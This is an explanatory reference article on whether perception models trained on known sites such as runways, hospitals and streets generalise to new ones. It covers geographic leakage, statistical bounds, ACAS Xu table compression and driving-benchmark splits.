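# Site-specific training and generalisation to new sites in safety-critical perception systems

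## Training for known sites and the question of new ones

A perception system is software that interprets the output of a camera, laser scanner (lidar), radar or medical scanner, for example to mark the runway in a video frame or a tumour in a scan. Most modern systems use machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to examples instead of writing rules. Developers must choose which places the examples come from. In site-specific training, some or all of them come from the sites where the system will work. A site is a place, such as a runway, street, railway line or hospital, that has the same combination of features on each visit. The alternative is to aim for a system that also works at unseen sites, which are absent from the training data.

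Suppose an airline wants a camera system to find the runway during landing at twelve named airports and nowhere else. Engineers film approaches to all twelve and train a model, which then finds the runway in nearly every test image. When someone tries it at a thirteenth airport, it mistakes a taxiway for the runway. The airline will never use the system there, but the error might also be a clue to what the model relies on at the other twelve. If so, it would matter a good deal.

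The example is invented, but it resembles real systems. *Land Safely! Daedalean's Visual Landing System* (Future Transport News, 2021) presented a video of eight landings in Florida, in which the company Daedalean marked some runways as "trained" and others as "untrained". Airbus (2026) is also working on camera-based landing and calls the technology far from commercial certification. A common design has three stages, which *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes for its collection of simulated runway images. A model draws a box around the runway, a second step locates the runway's corners inside the box, and a geometric calculation estimates the aircraft's position from the corners. An error in locating a corner therefore leads to an error in the estimated position.

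### How developers train and test a model

Training begins with labelled examples, such as images on which people or software have marked the corners of the runway. The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. An algorithm feeds an image through the function, measures how far the output is from the label, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. By the end the error on those images is low, but this is weak evidence that the model will work on other images, because a function with enough weights can store the right answer for every training image. Developers therefore keep some labelled images out of training, as a test set, and measure the error there to estimate generalisation. Condurache, in *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*, defines generalisation as the ability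 to decide correctly on previously unseen data.

A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training examples that do not recur in new ones. Even small statistical models do this. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) cites a model that predicts muscle injuries in elite footballers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.64 on the data used to develop it and 0.59 after a correction for overfitting. The correction removed more than a third of its apparent advantage over chance.

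A test set reveals overfitting only if it is independent of the training set, and images of the same place are not independent of each other. Suppose the engineers have 500 images from each of the twelve airports and set aside a random fifth of the 6,000 for testing. For each of the 1,200 test images, the training set then contains about 400 images of the same runway in the same surroundings. A model that has learned that the runway at one airport starts just beyond the lake will score as well as a model that has learned what runways look like, so the engineers cannot tell from the score which one they have.

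This overlap between training and test places is called geographic leakage. It rewards location memorisation, in which the weights store what a particular place looks like. A geographic split prevents the leakage by keeping every test place out of the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, judged images of the same runway too similar for a random split. They trained on 6,410 images from 22 runways and checked the model during development on 1,458 images from 5 others. Bougacha and colleagues went further and reserved about half of their airports for testing.

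Researchers in other fields have found the same problem. In *CITYREP* (2026), a benchmark for predicting quantities such as population across cities, random splits gave higher scores than spatial splits for most tasks and models. The inflation was largest where the samples were closest together, as expected if the models were filling in values from nearby samples. In *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026), driving models predicted road geometry that no camera could see, because training drives had passed through the same spot. When the researchers kept the test places out of the training data, the overlap between predicted and true walkways fell by more than half.

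### Three claims that need different tests

The developer of the twelve-airport system could be making any of three claims, each stronger than the last: that the system works at these airports as the engineers recorded them, that it will keep working there as the airports change, or that it will work at airports that were not in its training data.

Each claim needs different held-out data. For the airports as recorded, the engineers should hold back whole approaches, since neighbouring frames of one video are almost identical. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) lists splitting such frames between training and test sets as a separate form of leakage. For the airports as they change, the test images should come from later flights, preferably after a change of season or a repainting. For new airports, the engineers should hold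 back whole airports, for example by training on nine and testing on three.

*An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) draws a similar distinction in medical statistics between reproducibility, which is performance on another sample from the same population, and transferability, which is performance in a different population. A later period counts as a different population, as does another region. On that view, the claim that a system will keep working at the same twelve sites has more in common with the claim that it will work at a thirteenth than the airline might suppose. Alpers and Westphal also examined 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to test a medical prediction model on outside data, and only 50 stated specifically what kind of transfer the test was for.

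A model might cope with new airports in clear daylight and still fail at a familiar one in low sun, so a good score at new sites does not show that it can handle new conditions. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), the predecessor of *LARD 2.0*, has separate tasks for new places and new kinds of image. One is to find runways absent from training, in synthetic images like the training ones. Another is to find the training runways in real footage after training on synthetic images.

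The failure at the thirteenth airport has at least two possible explanations. The airport may have unusual markings, and the model may handle ordinary ones well. Or the model may never have learned to use markings and may instead locate runways by landmarks such as a lake or a hangar, in which case a new hangar at a familiar airport could cause it to fail.

This reference uses two working terms for this difference, neither of them standard. Benign specialisation means that a system performs better at known sites, keeps that advantage through ordinary changes there, and either is used only at those sites or detects when it has left them. Brittle overfitting means that a system scores well at known sites by relying on incidental cues and fails, often without warning, when the site changes or the system moves to a new one.

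The definition of benign specialisation covers how operators use the system as well as what the model has learned. The same weights can be benign in an aircraft that flies a fixed network and dangerous in a charter aircraft that flies wherever its customers choose. Some systems fit neither term exactly. For example, a model may rely on sensible cues but have no way to detect that it is at a new site.

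### The case for training on known sites

Stoschek (2025), in *Vision-Based Aircraft Functions for Autonomous Flight Systems*, states that 90% of aircraft operate at fewer than 10% of airports, so a finite list of runways could serve a large part of air traffic. A finite list is also easier to cover with data. Condurache argues that developers can collect the training data for a problem of limited variability in a limited number of rounds, but must keep collecting data for a highly varied problem as long as the system is in service.

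A known list of sites also lets the developers test the system on the sites where it will be used. Sperrin and colleagues make this case for medicine, using the example of a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. If Hospital A in Manchester wants to use the model, the test should measure how well it does on Hospital A's patients, and results from other hospitals add little. If Hospital B in London then wants to use it, Hospital B needs its own test, although the model has not changed. Sperrin and colleagues argue that a model is valid only for the places where somebody has checked it. They accept that a careful internal test may be enough when the development data already represent the place of use, although external validation (a test on data from hospitals that supplied no training data) is commonly treated as the gold standard.

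Training on local data can also improve performance. Sperrin and colleagues warn that insisting on broad applicability reduces performance in specific settings. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, simple models trained only on a hospital's own data often beat complex models trained elsewhere, though the task was to predict outcomes in intensive care and involved no images. Some roboticists seek this kind of gain, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) covers systems that train on the scene in front of them to plan better in it. The driving models that predicted a hidden stretch of road were also, in a narrow sense, right about the road. A bus that runs the same route every day could reasonably use knowledge of what lies behind a parked lorry, but reporting that knowledge as a detection would be an error.

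Aviation already approves some operations one runway at a time, even without machine learning, and a landing system is not considered defective for lacking approval on other runways. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 SPA.LVO.110 Aerodrome-related requirements, including instrument flight procedures* sets out how operators should assess airports for landings in poor visibility. Where records and a desk study cannot settle whether a runway is suitable, the operator has to verify each combination of aircraft type and runway, normally by flying approaches to it. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance in *ENR 5.7*, pilots must determine before an automatic landing that their equipment permits a safe one on that particular runway.

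### The case against

The precedent supports site-specific evidence but also limits it. The CAA lets an operator count earlier landings as evidence only if they took place on the same runway and nothing relevant has changed there since. It also asks operators of camera-based vision equipment to check whether the installed lights, incandescent or LED, suit that equipment. Changing bulbs is ordinary maintenance, but it can affect how well a camera detects the lights. Bougacha and colleagues found that the runway corners in a public database were usually a few metres out, and sometimes more where maintenance crews had renewed the markings.

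Testing cannot remove this problem, because a system is always tested before it is used. Sperrin and colleagues call the difference between the tested setting and the intended one a "validation gap", and note that some gap in time always remains. On the road, according to Abrecht and colleagues, seasons change, sensors age, and electric scooters that were absent from the training data appear in cities, where the system mistakes their riders for pedestrians. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) conclude in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that one favourable test, internal or external, does not show that a model works in its intended setting.

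One response is to keep the site-specific approach but repeat the testing. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) calls for recurring local validation instead of external validation. That seems right, but a repeated check finds a failure only after the change that caused it, and an aircraft on final approach has less room for error than a hospital reviewing last month's scans.

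The airports an aircraft uses can also change when it diverts in bad weather, its airline opens new routes, or its owner sells it to an operator with a different network. Airbus wants camera-based landing for airports that lack advanced ground equipment, and a list of busy, well-equipped airports would miss many of them. A developer can add airports one by one or keep a separately tuned model for each, but Sperrin and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily maintain many tailored models and track where each came from.

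Restricting a system to the sites it was trained on also takes some engineering. Airbus describes its landing aid as an independent source of position that is useful where satellite navigation is unavailable. If the system relied on satellite navigation to confirm that it was at one of its twelve airports, the check would fail when the landing aid was most needed. The system therefore needs another check, which can be coarse because airports lie kilometres apart. A flight plan or inertial sensors might be enough.

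The most serious objection is that remembered detail can hide weak perception. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, models trained on drives through one place passed it safely, while models that had never seen it turned too far left and scored zero. Anyone who saw only the good runs would have concluded that the models could read the road. Neural networks also tend to rely on context. Abrecht and colleagues mention an image classifier that reported a person after someone pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey. Condurache adds that models often fail with high internal confidence, so a model's confidence may not reveal the failure.

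This objection is the reason to test at unseen sites even when nobody will fly there. The engineers can train a copy of the model on nine of the twelve airports and test it on the other three. If the copy does well, their method probably teaches a model about runways in general, and the version trained on all twelve probably benefits from that. This is still an inference, because the test measured the copy and the aircraft will carry the version trained on all twelve. Alpers and Westphal stress the same distinction between the performance of one fixed model and the expected performance of the procedure that produces models. If the copy does badly, the system may still be safe at its twelve airports, but the developers must explain what it uses to find the runway and how stable that is.

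The thirteenth airport is not in itself a hazard for the airline as long as something reliably keeps the system from operating there. Testing the system on data from that airport is an inexpensive way to find weaknesses that may also affect it at the other twelve.

### The stated conditions of use, and the evidence

Whether poor performance at a thirteenth airport counts as a failure depends on the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its developers designed it to work. The standard definition for automated driving, which Abrecht and colleagues quote from the engineering body SAE, includes restrictions on geography, environment and time of day. A list of twelve airports can therefore be part of an ODD. Other developers define theirs much more widely. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) starts from the infinite set of images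 that a camera could record during landings on an extremely large set of runways.

A short list of sites limits the locations but not the variation in weather, light and angle of approach, so developers still have to show coverage, meaning that their data represent the conditions in the ODD. Even a carefully built dataset can fail to match the ODD. When Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 synthetic training images from *LARD* against their own ODD, only about 64% fell inside it. They also tried runtime monitors, which check during use whether the system's input or output can still be relied on. One compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach, and a check of this kind could restrict a twelve-airport system to those airports.

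Several kinds of evidence bear on different claims. Statistical theory limits what can be inferred about a new site from any number of known ones. Experiments that withhold sites from training measure the drop in performance at unseen sites, and researchers probe what a model relies on to find the cause. Flight tests and multi-hospital studies evaluate systems on real aircraft and real patients instead of benchmarks, while comparisons of training strategies test whether more sites or more local data would have helped. Assurance documents set out the developers' argument that their data cover the ODD. Observation in use is the most direct test of whether a system keeps working as its sites change, but it is possible only once the system is in service.

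## What statistics can promise about known and new sites

The number of independent observations in a test limits what a developer can conclude from it. Textbook formulas treat every image as an independent random draw from everything the system will see in use, but images of one site are not independent. If a model mistakes a taxiway for the runway in one frame, it will probably do the same in the next frame and on the next visit, and a hundred such errors may have a single cause.

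### How many independent images a site is worth

Let m be the number of images from each site and ρ (rho) the correlation between the model's results on two images from the same site. With ρ at 0, a failure on one image does not make a failure on the next any likelier. With ρ at 1, all the images from a site succeed or fail together. If the images were independent, the variance of their average would be the variance of a single result divided by m. Correlation multiplies this by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

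1 + (m − 1)ρ

The 1 in the design effect represents an image's own variance, and the rest represents its covariance with the m − 1 other images from its site. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the number of independent images that would estimate the average equally well.

Dario and colleagues' development set has 1,458 images from 5 runways, or about 292 per runway. If the correlation ρ between images of the same runway is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 290.6 × 0.2, or about 59, so the 1,458 images give about as much information as 25 independent ones. If the detector succeeded on 90% of the images, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, compared with about 1.5 for 1,458 independent images.

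Taking more pictures of the same five runways hardly helps. A hundred images from each would be equivalent to 24 independent images, and a million from each to 25, because the equivalent number cannot exceed the number of sites divided by ρ. A sixth runway would raise that limit by five.

The ρ of 0.2 is only an illustration. At 0.05 the same test set would be worth about 94 independent images, and at 0.5 about 10. Developers can estimate ρ by comparing how much results vary between sites with how much they vary within one, but an estimate from five sites is unreliable. Its value also depends on the model. A detector that uses the painted markings common to all runways will spread its errors fairly evenly across unseen airports, so ρ will be low. If the detector uses local landmarks instead, ρ will be higher because it will do well at some airports and badly at others.

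This calculation is for a claim about runways in general. An airline that will only ever use those five runways has tested all of them, so the differences between them no longer add uncertainty. The effect of weather, light and flight path is still uncertain, so the engineers should count approaches or days instead of runways. They can reduce that uncertainty by flying to the same runways again, which is the main statistical advantage of a fixed list of sites. Another hundred flights to a known runway would reveal almost nothing about an airport not on the list.

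Counting approaches still gives far smaller numbers than counting frames. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a runway detector from Xwing, which develops autonomous cargo aircraft. They kept each landing sequence entirely in either the training data or the test set. The test set had 3,488 images from nine flights, and for most safety questions the number of flights matters more.

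### The average site and the next one

A random-effects model separates the two sources of variation. It treats each result as a sum:

performance = overall mean + site effect + noise

The site effect is the difference between performance at one site and the average over sites. The noise is the variation between repeated tests at the same site. The correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from site effects.

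With this model a developer can answer two questions that are easy to confuse: how well the system does on average over all sites, which calls for a confidence interval for the mean, and how well it will do at one particular new site, which calls for a prediction interval.

Suppose a developer tests a model at ten unseen sites, with enough images at each to make the noise negligible. The average is 90%, and the standard deviation between sites is 3 points. The standard error of the mean is 3 divided by the square root of 10, or 0.95 points. Multiplying by 2.26, the value for ten observations, gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of about 88% to 92%. A single new site will also differ from the mean, so the standard deviation for predicting its result is 3 × √(1 + 1/10), or 3.15 points. The 95% prediction interval for that site is about 83% to 97%.

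Measuring more sites narrows the confidence interval but barely changes the prediction interval, because measurement doesn't reduce the differences between sites. With a hundred sites and the same spread, the mean would lie between about 89.4% and 90.6%, and a new site between about 84% and 96%. A hospital deciding whether to install a scan reader therefore needs the prediction interval. If it requires 85%, the ten-site result implies about a 7% chance that the reader will fall short there, although the whole confidence interval for the mean lies above 85%.

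The developer needs neither interval for any of the ten tested sites, because each has its own result. The uncertainty about a tested site depends on the noise in its result and on any change at the site since the test.

The prediction interval also assumes that site effects follow a bell curve, and ten sites are too few to establish that. Nine sites at 90.9% and one at 81.5% also have a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The formula gives the same interval, 83% to 97%, which excludes the site at 81.5%. If most sites are ordinary and a few have some feature that makes the model fail, such as unusual markings, the developer should publish the result for every site and find out why the model did badly at the one with the low score.

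### Counting sites as trials

For a safety argument, the share of sites where the system fails may matter more than its average score. To measure that share, the developer has to define a failing site, for example as a runway that the system misses on more than a stated fraction of approaches, and test each site enough to tell whether it meets the definition. Each site then counts as one trial.

Let p be the unknown share of failing sites. If the developer picks n sites at random, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, since with any larger share a clean result would be an even rarer piece of luck. Solving for p gives:

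p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Unseen sites tested, all passing | Share of sites that may still fail (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 22 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Success at all five tested airports is thus compatible with failure at almost half of all airports. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 sites without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. If the system fails at one site, a 5% bound takes 93 sites.

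These figures hold only if the developer chooses the sites at random from the population the claim covers, for example by drawing lots from a list of every eligible airport. Developers usually test where they have permission, customers or existing data, and these places tend to resemble the training sites. If 299 airports in one country use the same marking standard, passing at all of them does not give a 1% bound for airports worldwide. Testing more sites of the same kind does not correct this bias, and the formula does not detect it.

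A site also stops counting as unseen once its results have influenced the model. If a detector fails at the fortieth airport and the engineers retrain it on images from there, the other 39 passes are results for the old model, not the retrained one. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn that trying several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantees unless it is carefully controlled. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate certification team hold the test data and describe failures to the engineers only in general terms. This reduces the amount of test information that reaches the engineers but doesn't eliminate it.

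If the airline uses only twelve airports, it can test them all, so this problem arises for approaches but not for sites. In a worked example, Durand and colleagues require their runway detector to fail at most once in 10,000 approaches. By the same formula, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. Nine flights without a failure, counted as one approach each, would show with the same confidence only that the failure rate is at most 28%.

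Durand and colleagues estimate the failure probability in simulation, using an algorithm that concentrates its samples near the boundary between success and failure. A short demonstration with 33 iterations gave an estimate of 5.8 failures per 1,000 approaches, 58 times the allowed rate. Simulation can supply the missing numbers, but the estimate applies to simulated runways, and its value depends on how closely those runways match real ones, so they ask for flight tests to validate the simulator.

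### What generalisation bounds assume

Learning theory provides a more general kind of guarantee. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on the data the developers have and its expected error on new data. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on this gap, or on the expected error itself, that holds with a stated confidence.

Condurache derives a simple one, using the same reasoning as the count of flawless sites. Suppose a model has a true error rate above ε. The chance that it nevertheless gets all m independent training examples right is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). Training, however, selects one model from a large set of candidates, and any bad candidate might get through by luck. With C candidates, the chance that at least one does so is at most C times as large. Setting this chance equal to a small number δ (delta), the accepted risk that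 the guarantee is wrong, gives:

ε = (ln C + ln(1/δ)) / m

Choosing the model after seeing the data therefore adds a term, ln C, to the bound. A neural network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln C is about 22 million. With 10,000 training images, the bound on the error rate is more than 2,000, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Theorists have replaced the count of possible settings with subtler measures of complexity, with mixed success. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a project by Airbus Protect and two partners, reports tests of several bounds on aviation tasks. The bounds were precise for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep networks, the kind that interpret images.

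Developers can avoid the penalty by testing the finished model on data that played no part in training. For a test on n independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap by √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) with confidence 1 − δ. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis with the manufacturer Leonardo Helicopters, shows how a safety assessment could use such a margin. The thesis measures how often a model's error exceeds a safety threshold. For a function whose failure would be "major", it allows a rate of at most 5% minus the margin, with δ set at 0.0001.

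At that confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 5.8 points for 1,458 independent images, which uses up the whole allowance. Reducing the margin to one point takes almost 50,000 independent images. If the images come from five randomly chosen runways and the claim is about runways in general, each runway's average counts as a single observation, and the margin becomes 99.5 points. Even with sharper formulas for low failure rates, five runways without a single failure would give an upper bound of 84% on the failure rate at this confidence.

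An average can also conceal a bad site. If an airport receives 2% of the landings and the system always fails there, it adds only two points to the overall rate. Dalla Corte's thesis addresses this kind of problem with a second limit, 7.5% for major failures, in each of the worst-performing parts of the design domain, such as dusk with poor visibility. A site could be treated as such a part. But Dalla Corte applies no statistical margin to these local figures, arguing that collecting more samples there would distort the balance of the data. In the thesis's illustrative table, the worst group has a rate of 4.8% on 96 images. If the true rate were 10%, a rate that low would still occur about one time in fourteen, so the local limit needs a margin more than the global one does. A separate test set for each group would supply the extra samples without disturbing the balance of the main one.

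All these bounds assume that the developers' data come from the same distribution as the data in use, with the same mix of cases as well as the same range. Dalla Corte's conditions are complete and representative data, accurate labels, and a relation between input and correct output that stays the same over time. Cima and colleagues say that checking whether inputs fit the development distribution is an "essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks for systems that monitor both the range and the distribution of their inputs, and gives drift in that distribution as an example of what developers should look for in service.

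For the twelve-airport system, the relevant distribution is the airline's own flights. A bound computed from representative data at those airports is a valid guarantee for them, even if the model has memorised every hangar. The guarantee does not extend to a thirteenth airport, and it can also stop holding for the original twelve if the airline changes how often it flies to each one. For example, if the system succeeds on 95% of approaches at one airport and 70% at another, its overall success rate is 92.5% when the schedule splits 90 to 10 between them and 82.5% when it splits evenly.

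### When the new site differs from the known ones

Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound in 2010 that drops the assumption of identical distributions. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patch of an image belongs to a runway, and it limits the error on a new "target" domain by three quantities:

target error ≤ source error + divergence + λ

The source error is the model's error rate on the domain its training data came from, here the known sites. Developers can measure it with held-out images from those sites.

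Any two models that the engineers could have ended up with disagree at some rate on images from the known sites and at some rate on images from the new one. The divergence between the two domains is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of models in the family. For example, a model that finds the runway by its markings and one that finds it by the lake agree at the known airports. At an airport without a lake they disagree, and at least one of them must be wrong. A large divergence means that such pairs exist. Estimating it takes images from the new site but no labels, because disagreement between models can be measured without knowing the right answer.

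The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest combined error that any single model in the family achieves on the two domains. It is large if the domains conflict, for example if a pale strip with edge lines is a runway at one airport and an identical-looking strip is a taxiway at another. Measuring λ takes labelled images from the new site, which a developer usually lacks.

The bound is 33% when the source error is 2%, the divergence is 0.30 and λ is 1%. The actual error might be 3%, because the bound allows for the worst pair of models in the family and training may have produced a good one. The divergence tends to be large for deep networks, because the family is so flexible that it almost certainly contains two networks that agree at every known site and disagree at the new one. The bound is then too high to use in a safety case.

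The bound remains useful because it identifies which terms must be small. When the known sites are varied, fewer pairs of models agree on all of them but disagree elsewhere. Restricting the family of models, for example to those that can use only the runway's outline and markings, has the same effect, but λ rises if engineers remove information that the task requires. The target domain can also be a known site a year later. The divergence there is close to zero on the day of training and grows as the site changes. EASA's concept paper warns that a model reused in a different design domain can give inaccurate results.

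### A table that a network may memorise

For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, engineers want a neural network to store its training data. The system takes the distance, bearing, heading and speeds of two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and its own previous advice. It then either reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The designers computed the scores for each piece of advice in advance and stored them in a table. One version of the table covered 120 million states and took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to reproduce it in 2.4 megabytes.

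Overfitting is not a concern for the table, because its entries are the complete set of cases and the right answer to each is recorded. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* accordingly describes the objective as a model that completely fits the tables. A computer can compare the network with every entry, so no design effect or generalisation bound is needed.

Such comparisons have found errors. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) checked five of the 45 networks that researchers most often use for this task against tables of nearly 90 million states each. The networks matched the table in 92% to 99% of states where its advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it required a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% agreement on turns for a network trained with extra penalties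 for putting the wrong advice first. The difference in tables, and perhaps in networks, may explain the gap. In either case, an overall average would have been misleading, because no action is needed in most of the table's states.

Exhaustive checking also makes repair possible. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Safety Net", which adds small lookup tables to the networks so that the combination loses nothing. Boniol and colleagues instead replace the network with a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no tests that encodes the advice. This reduces each table from 944 megabytes to under 3, and they checked the resulting program against every entry. The diagram stores only the advice and not the scores, so it cannot handle encounters with several aircraft at once.

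A network that copies the table perfectly also copies its flaws. Boniol and colleagues tested the tables against ten rules of sensible behaviour that other researchers had proposed and had verified on some of the networks, and four of the rules fail somewhere in the tables. Real encounters also fall between the table's grid points, so the system has to use the nearest one. In simulations of millions of encounters, the networks of Julian and colleagues did better than the original table on most measures, apparently because they smoothed over the jumps between grid points. An exact match with the table can be fully checked, but it is only a proxy for safe flight.

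Training on a known runway covers only a sample of the images a camera could capture there. Durand and colleagues recommend "healthy" overfitting, which means training on all 65 airports where Xwing's cargo airline operates, and on the alternates for diversions. They expect good detection because the model will have been trained on every runway where it is used. But the images in service will differ from the training images. The number of possible one-megapixel greyscale images with 256 shades has more than two million digits. Only a tiny fraction of them could come from a camera on approach, but nobody can list that fraction, and no dataset gives the right answer for every image in it.

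The inputs differ in kind as well as number. An ACAS Xu state consists of seven quantities that experts selected because they are relevant to collisions. Werner and colleagues, defining the design domain of a similar system, replace absolute altitude with the altitude difference between the two aircraft, because only the difference affects the advice. Nobody selects the contents of a camera image in this way, and training can use anything in it. The ACAS Xu table also stays the same until someone issues a new version, whereas repainting a runway threshold changes the images at a known airport without any change to the software.

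Some facts about a known runway do resemble table entries. The surveyed positions of its corners, for example, are a short list of numbers. If a system stores those coordinates and uses the camera only to find the corners in the image, engineers can check each memorised number directly. How reliably the system will find the corners in next winter's images still has to be estimated from a sample of approaches that the model has not seen.

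## Driving benchmarks with the test places withheld

Cars that collect driving data drive the same streets repeatedly, so researchers can measure how much a model gains from having seen a place. They can train one model on drives through a street and another only on drives elsewhere, then test both on a separate drive through that street. Each site in these experiments is a stretch of road, and one dataset covers many sites.

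### Recalling a map and estimating one

Researchers first noticed the effect in online mapping. An online mapping model uses a car's camera images, sometimes with lidar, to map the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car. Surveyed maps are expensive to make and keep current, so developers want models that work on streets nobody has mapped. Most researchers train and test these models on nuScenes, which has 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, or Argoverse 2, which has 1,000 drives in six US cities.

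The makers of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 designed them mainly for detecting and tracking vehicles, and they assigned whole drives to training, validation (the set researchers consult during development) or testing. This prevents the same parked car from appearing in both training and test images, but the same roads appear in all three sets. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) found that 79% of nuScenes validation images and 85% of its test images came from within 5 metres of a training image. In Argoverse 2 the shares were 45% and 42%. The models usually map an area 60 metres long and 30 metres wide, so a training image taken 5 metres further back in the same lane covers about 92% of the same area.

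Lilja and colleagues distinguish two ways to obtain such a map. In map retrieval, the system works out where the car is and looks up the surroundings in a stored map. In map estimation, it infers the surroundings from current sensor data. Retrieval is a legitimate method, but it needs accurate positioning and an up-to-date map. A network trained on overlapping drives can learn an unintended form of retrieval. It links the look of a building or traffic sign to the map labels that accompanied it in training, and reproduces those labels when the same object appears again. Engineers cannot inspect or correct this implicit map, and a benchmark for map estimation scores a retrieved line the same as an estimated one.

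Lilja and colleagues drew new geographic splits for nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Their "near extrapolation" split assigns whole areas of each city to training, validation or testing, so the test streets are new but the city is familiar. They drew the borders by hand to keep the mix of residential, commercial and industrial areas similar in each set. With this split, only about 1% of nuScenes test images lie within 5 metres of a training image, and no Argoverse 2 test images do. Their "far extrapolation" split withholds whole cities or city districts.

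The usual score for online mapping runs from 0 to 100. It averages the results for three limits, counting a predicted line as correct if it lies within 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres of the true one. On nuScenes, the near split cut the validation score of MapTRv2, a leading model at the time, from 61.5 to 26.7 and its test score from 72.7 to 26.2. Every other model tested also lost heavily. On Argoverse 2, which covers more than three times the area and had less overlap to begin with, MapTRv2's test score fell less, from 65.3 to 55.2. The far split reduced its nuScenes score further, to 21.4.

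Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023) had also reported the overlap in *StreamMapNet* and proposed a split that removes most of it. Their model scored 63.4 on the original nuScenes split and 33.9 on the new one.

An experiment by Lilja and colleagues shows how a leaky split can mislead a developer about what data to collect. Researchers normally train on only some of the nuScenes frames. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same drives, for about the same number of steps, raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the near split. The extra frames made the implicit map denser without teaching the model much about roads in general. Adding the validation areas to the training set added only about a fifth more images, but they came from new streets, and the test score on the near split rose from 26.2 to 28.7.

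Ordinary remedies for overfitting did not help either. Lilja and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of training rounds and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), but the score stayed near 27. These remedies target chance patterns, but the look of a particular junction recurs whenever the test drives pass through it.

### How much of the fall is memory

Location memorisation accounts for only part of the drop from 61.5 to 26.7, because a geographic split also changes the road layouts. A model that saw no five-way junctions in training may fail at one even if it has not memorised any locations.

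Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, separated the effect of distance from that of unfamiliar road layouts. For each validation image, they measured the distance to the nearest training image and how closely its road layout matched the most similar one in the training set. These measures are correlated because images taken close together usually show the same road. The researchers therefore chose images with equally familiar road layouts and compared the errors at places near to and far from the training places. MapTRv2's median error was 25% larger at the far places on the original nuScenes split and 7% larger on Argoverse 2. MapQR's was 57% larger on nuScenes.

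Models therefore do memorise locations, but differences in road layout also increase their error. Among images far from any training place, the error rose by about 21 centimetres for each extra metre of difference in layout. The near split removes almost all the geographic overlap between training and validation roads, and also raises their average difference in layout from 8.3 to 14.7 metres. With this change, the median error of MapTRv2 rose from 1.9 to 4.1 metres. However, the 25% probably understates the share due to memorisation, because Hubbertz and colleagues counted a place as far if it was more than 5 metres from a training image, and a model that has memorised a road from 6 metres away still has most of it stored.

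Another way to isolate the effect is to keep the original split and group its validation scenes by how much they overlap with the training drives. Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues (2026) did this in *AerialFusionMapNet* for a model that combines the car's cameras with an aerial photograph of the location. The photograph is the same file on every visit, so at a known site the model receives part of its training input again. The model scored 84.4 on the whole validation set. It scored 87.2 on the 5,295 images from scenes that training drives had largely covered, 62.8 on the 441 images with partial overlap and 54.0 on the 283 images from scenes with little or none. When they retrained the model on a geographic split, it scored 54.7, close to its score on the scenes with little or no overlap.

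The agreement between the two estimates is reassuring because they come from different training runs and different test images. But 283 images are only about seven drives, since a nuScenes drive has 40 labelled frames on average. With a larger map area of 100 by 50 metres, scenes with partial overlap scored 36.1, below the 39.3 for scenes with little or none, and a shortage of independent scenes would explain that reversal. Both scores are still far below the 90.1 for scenes inside the training area.

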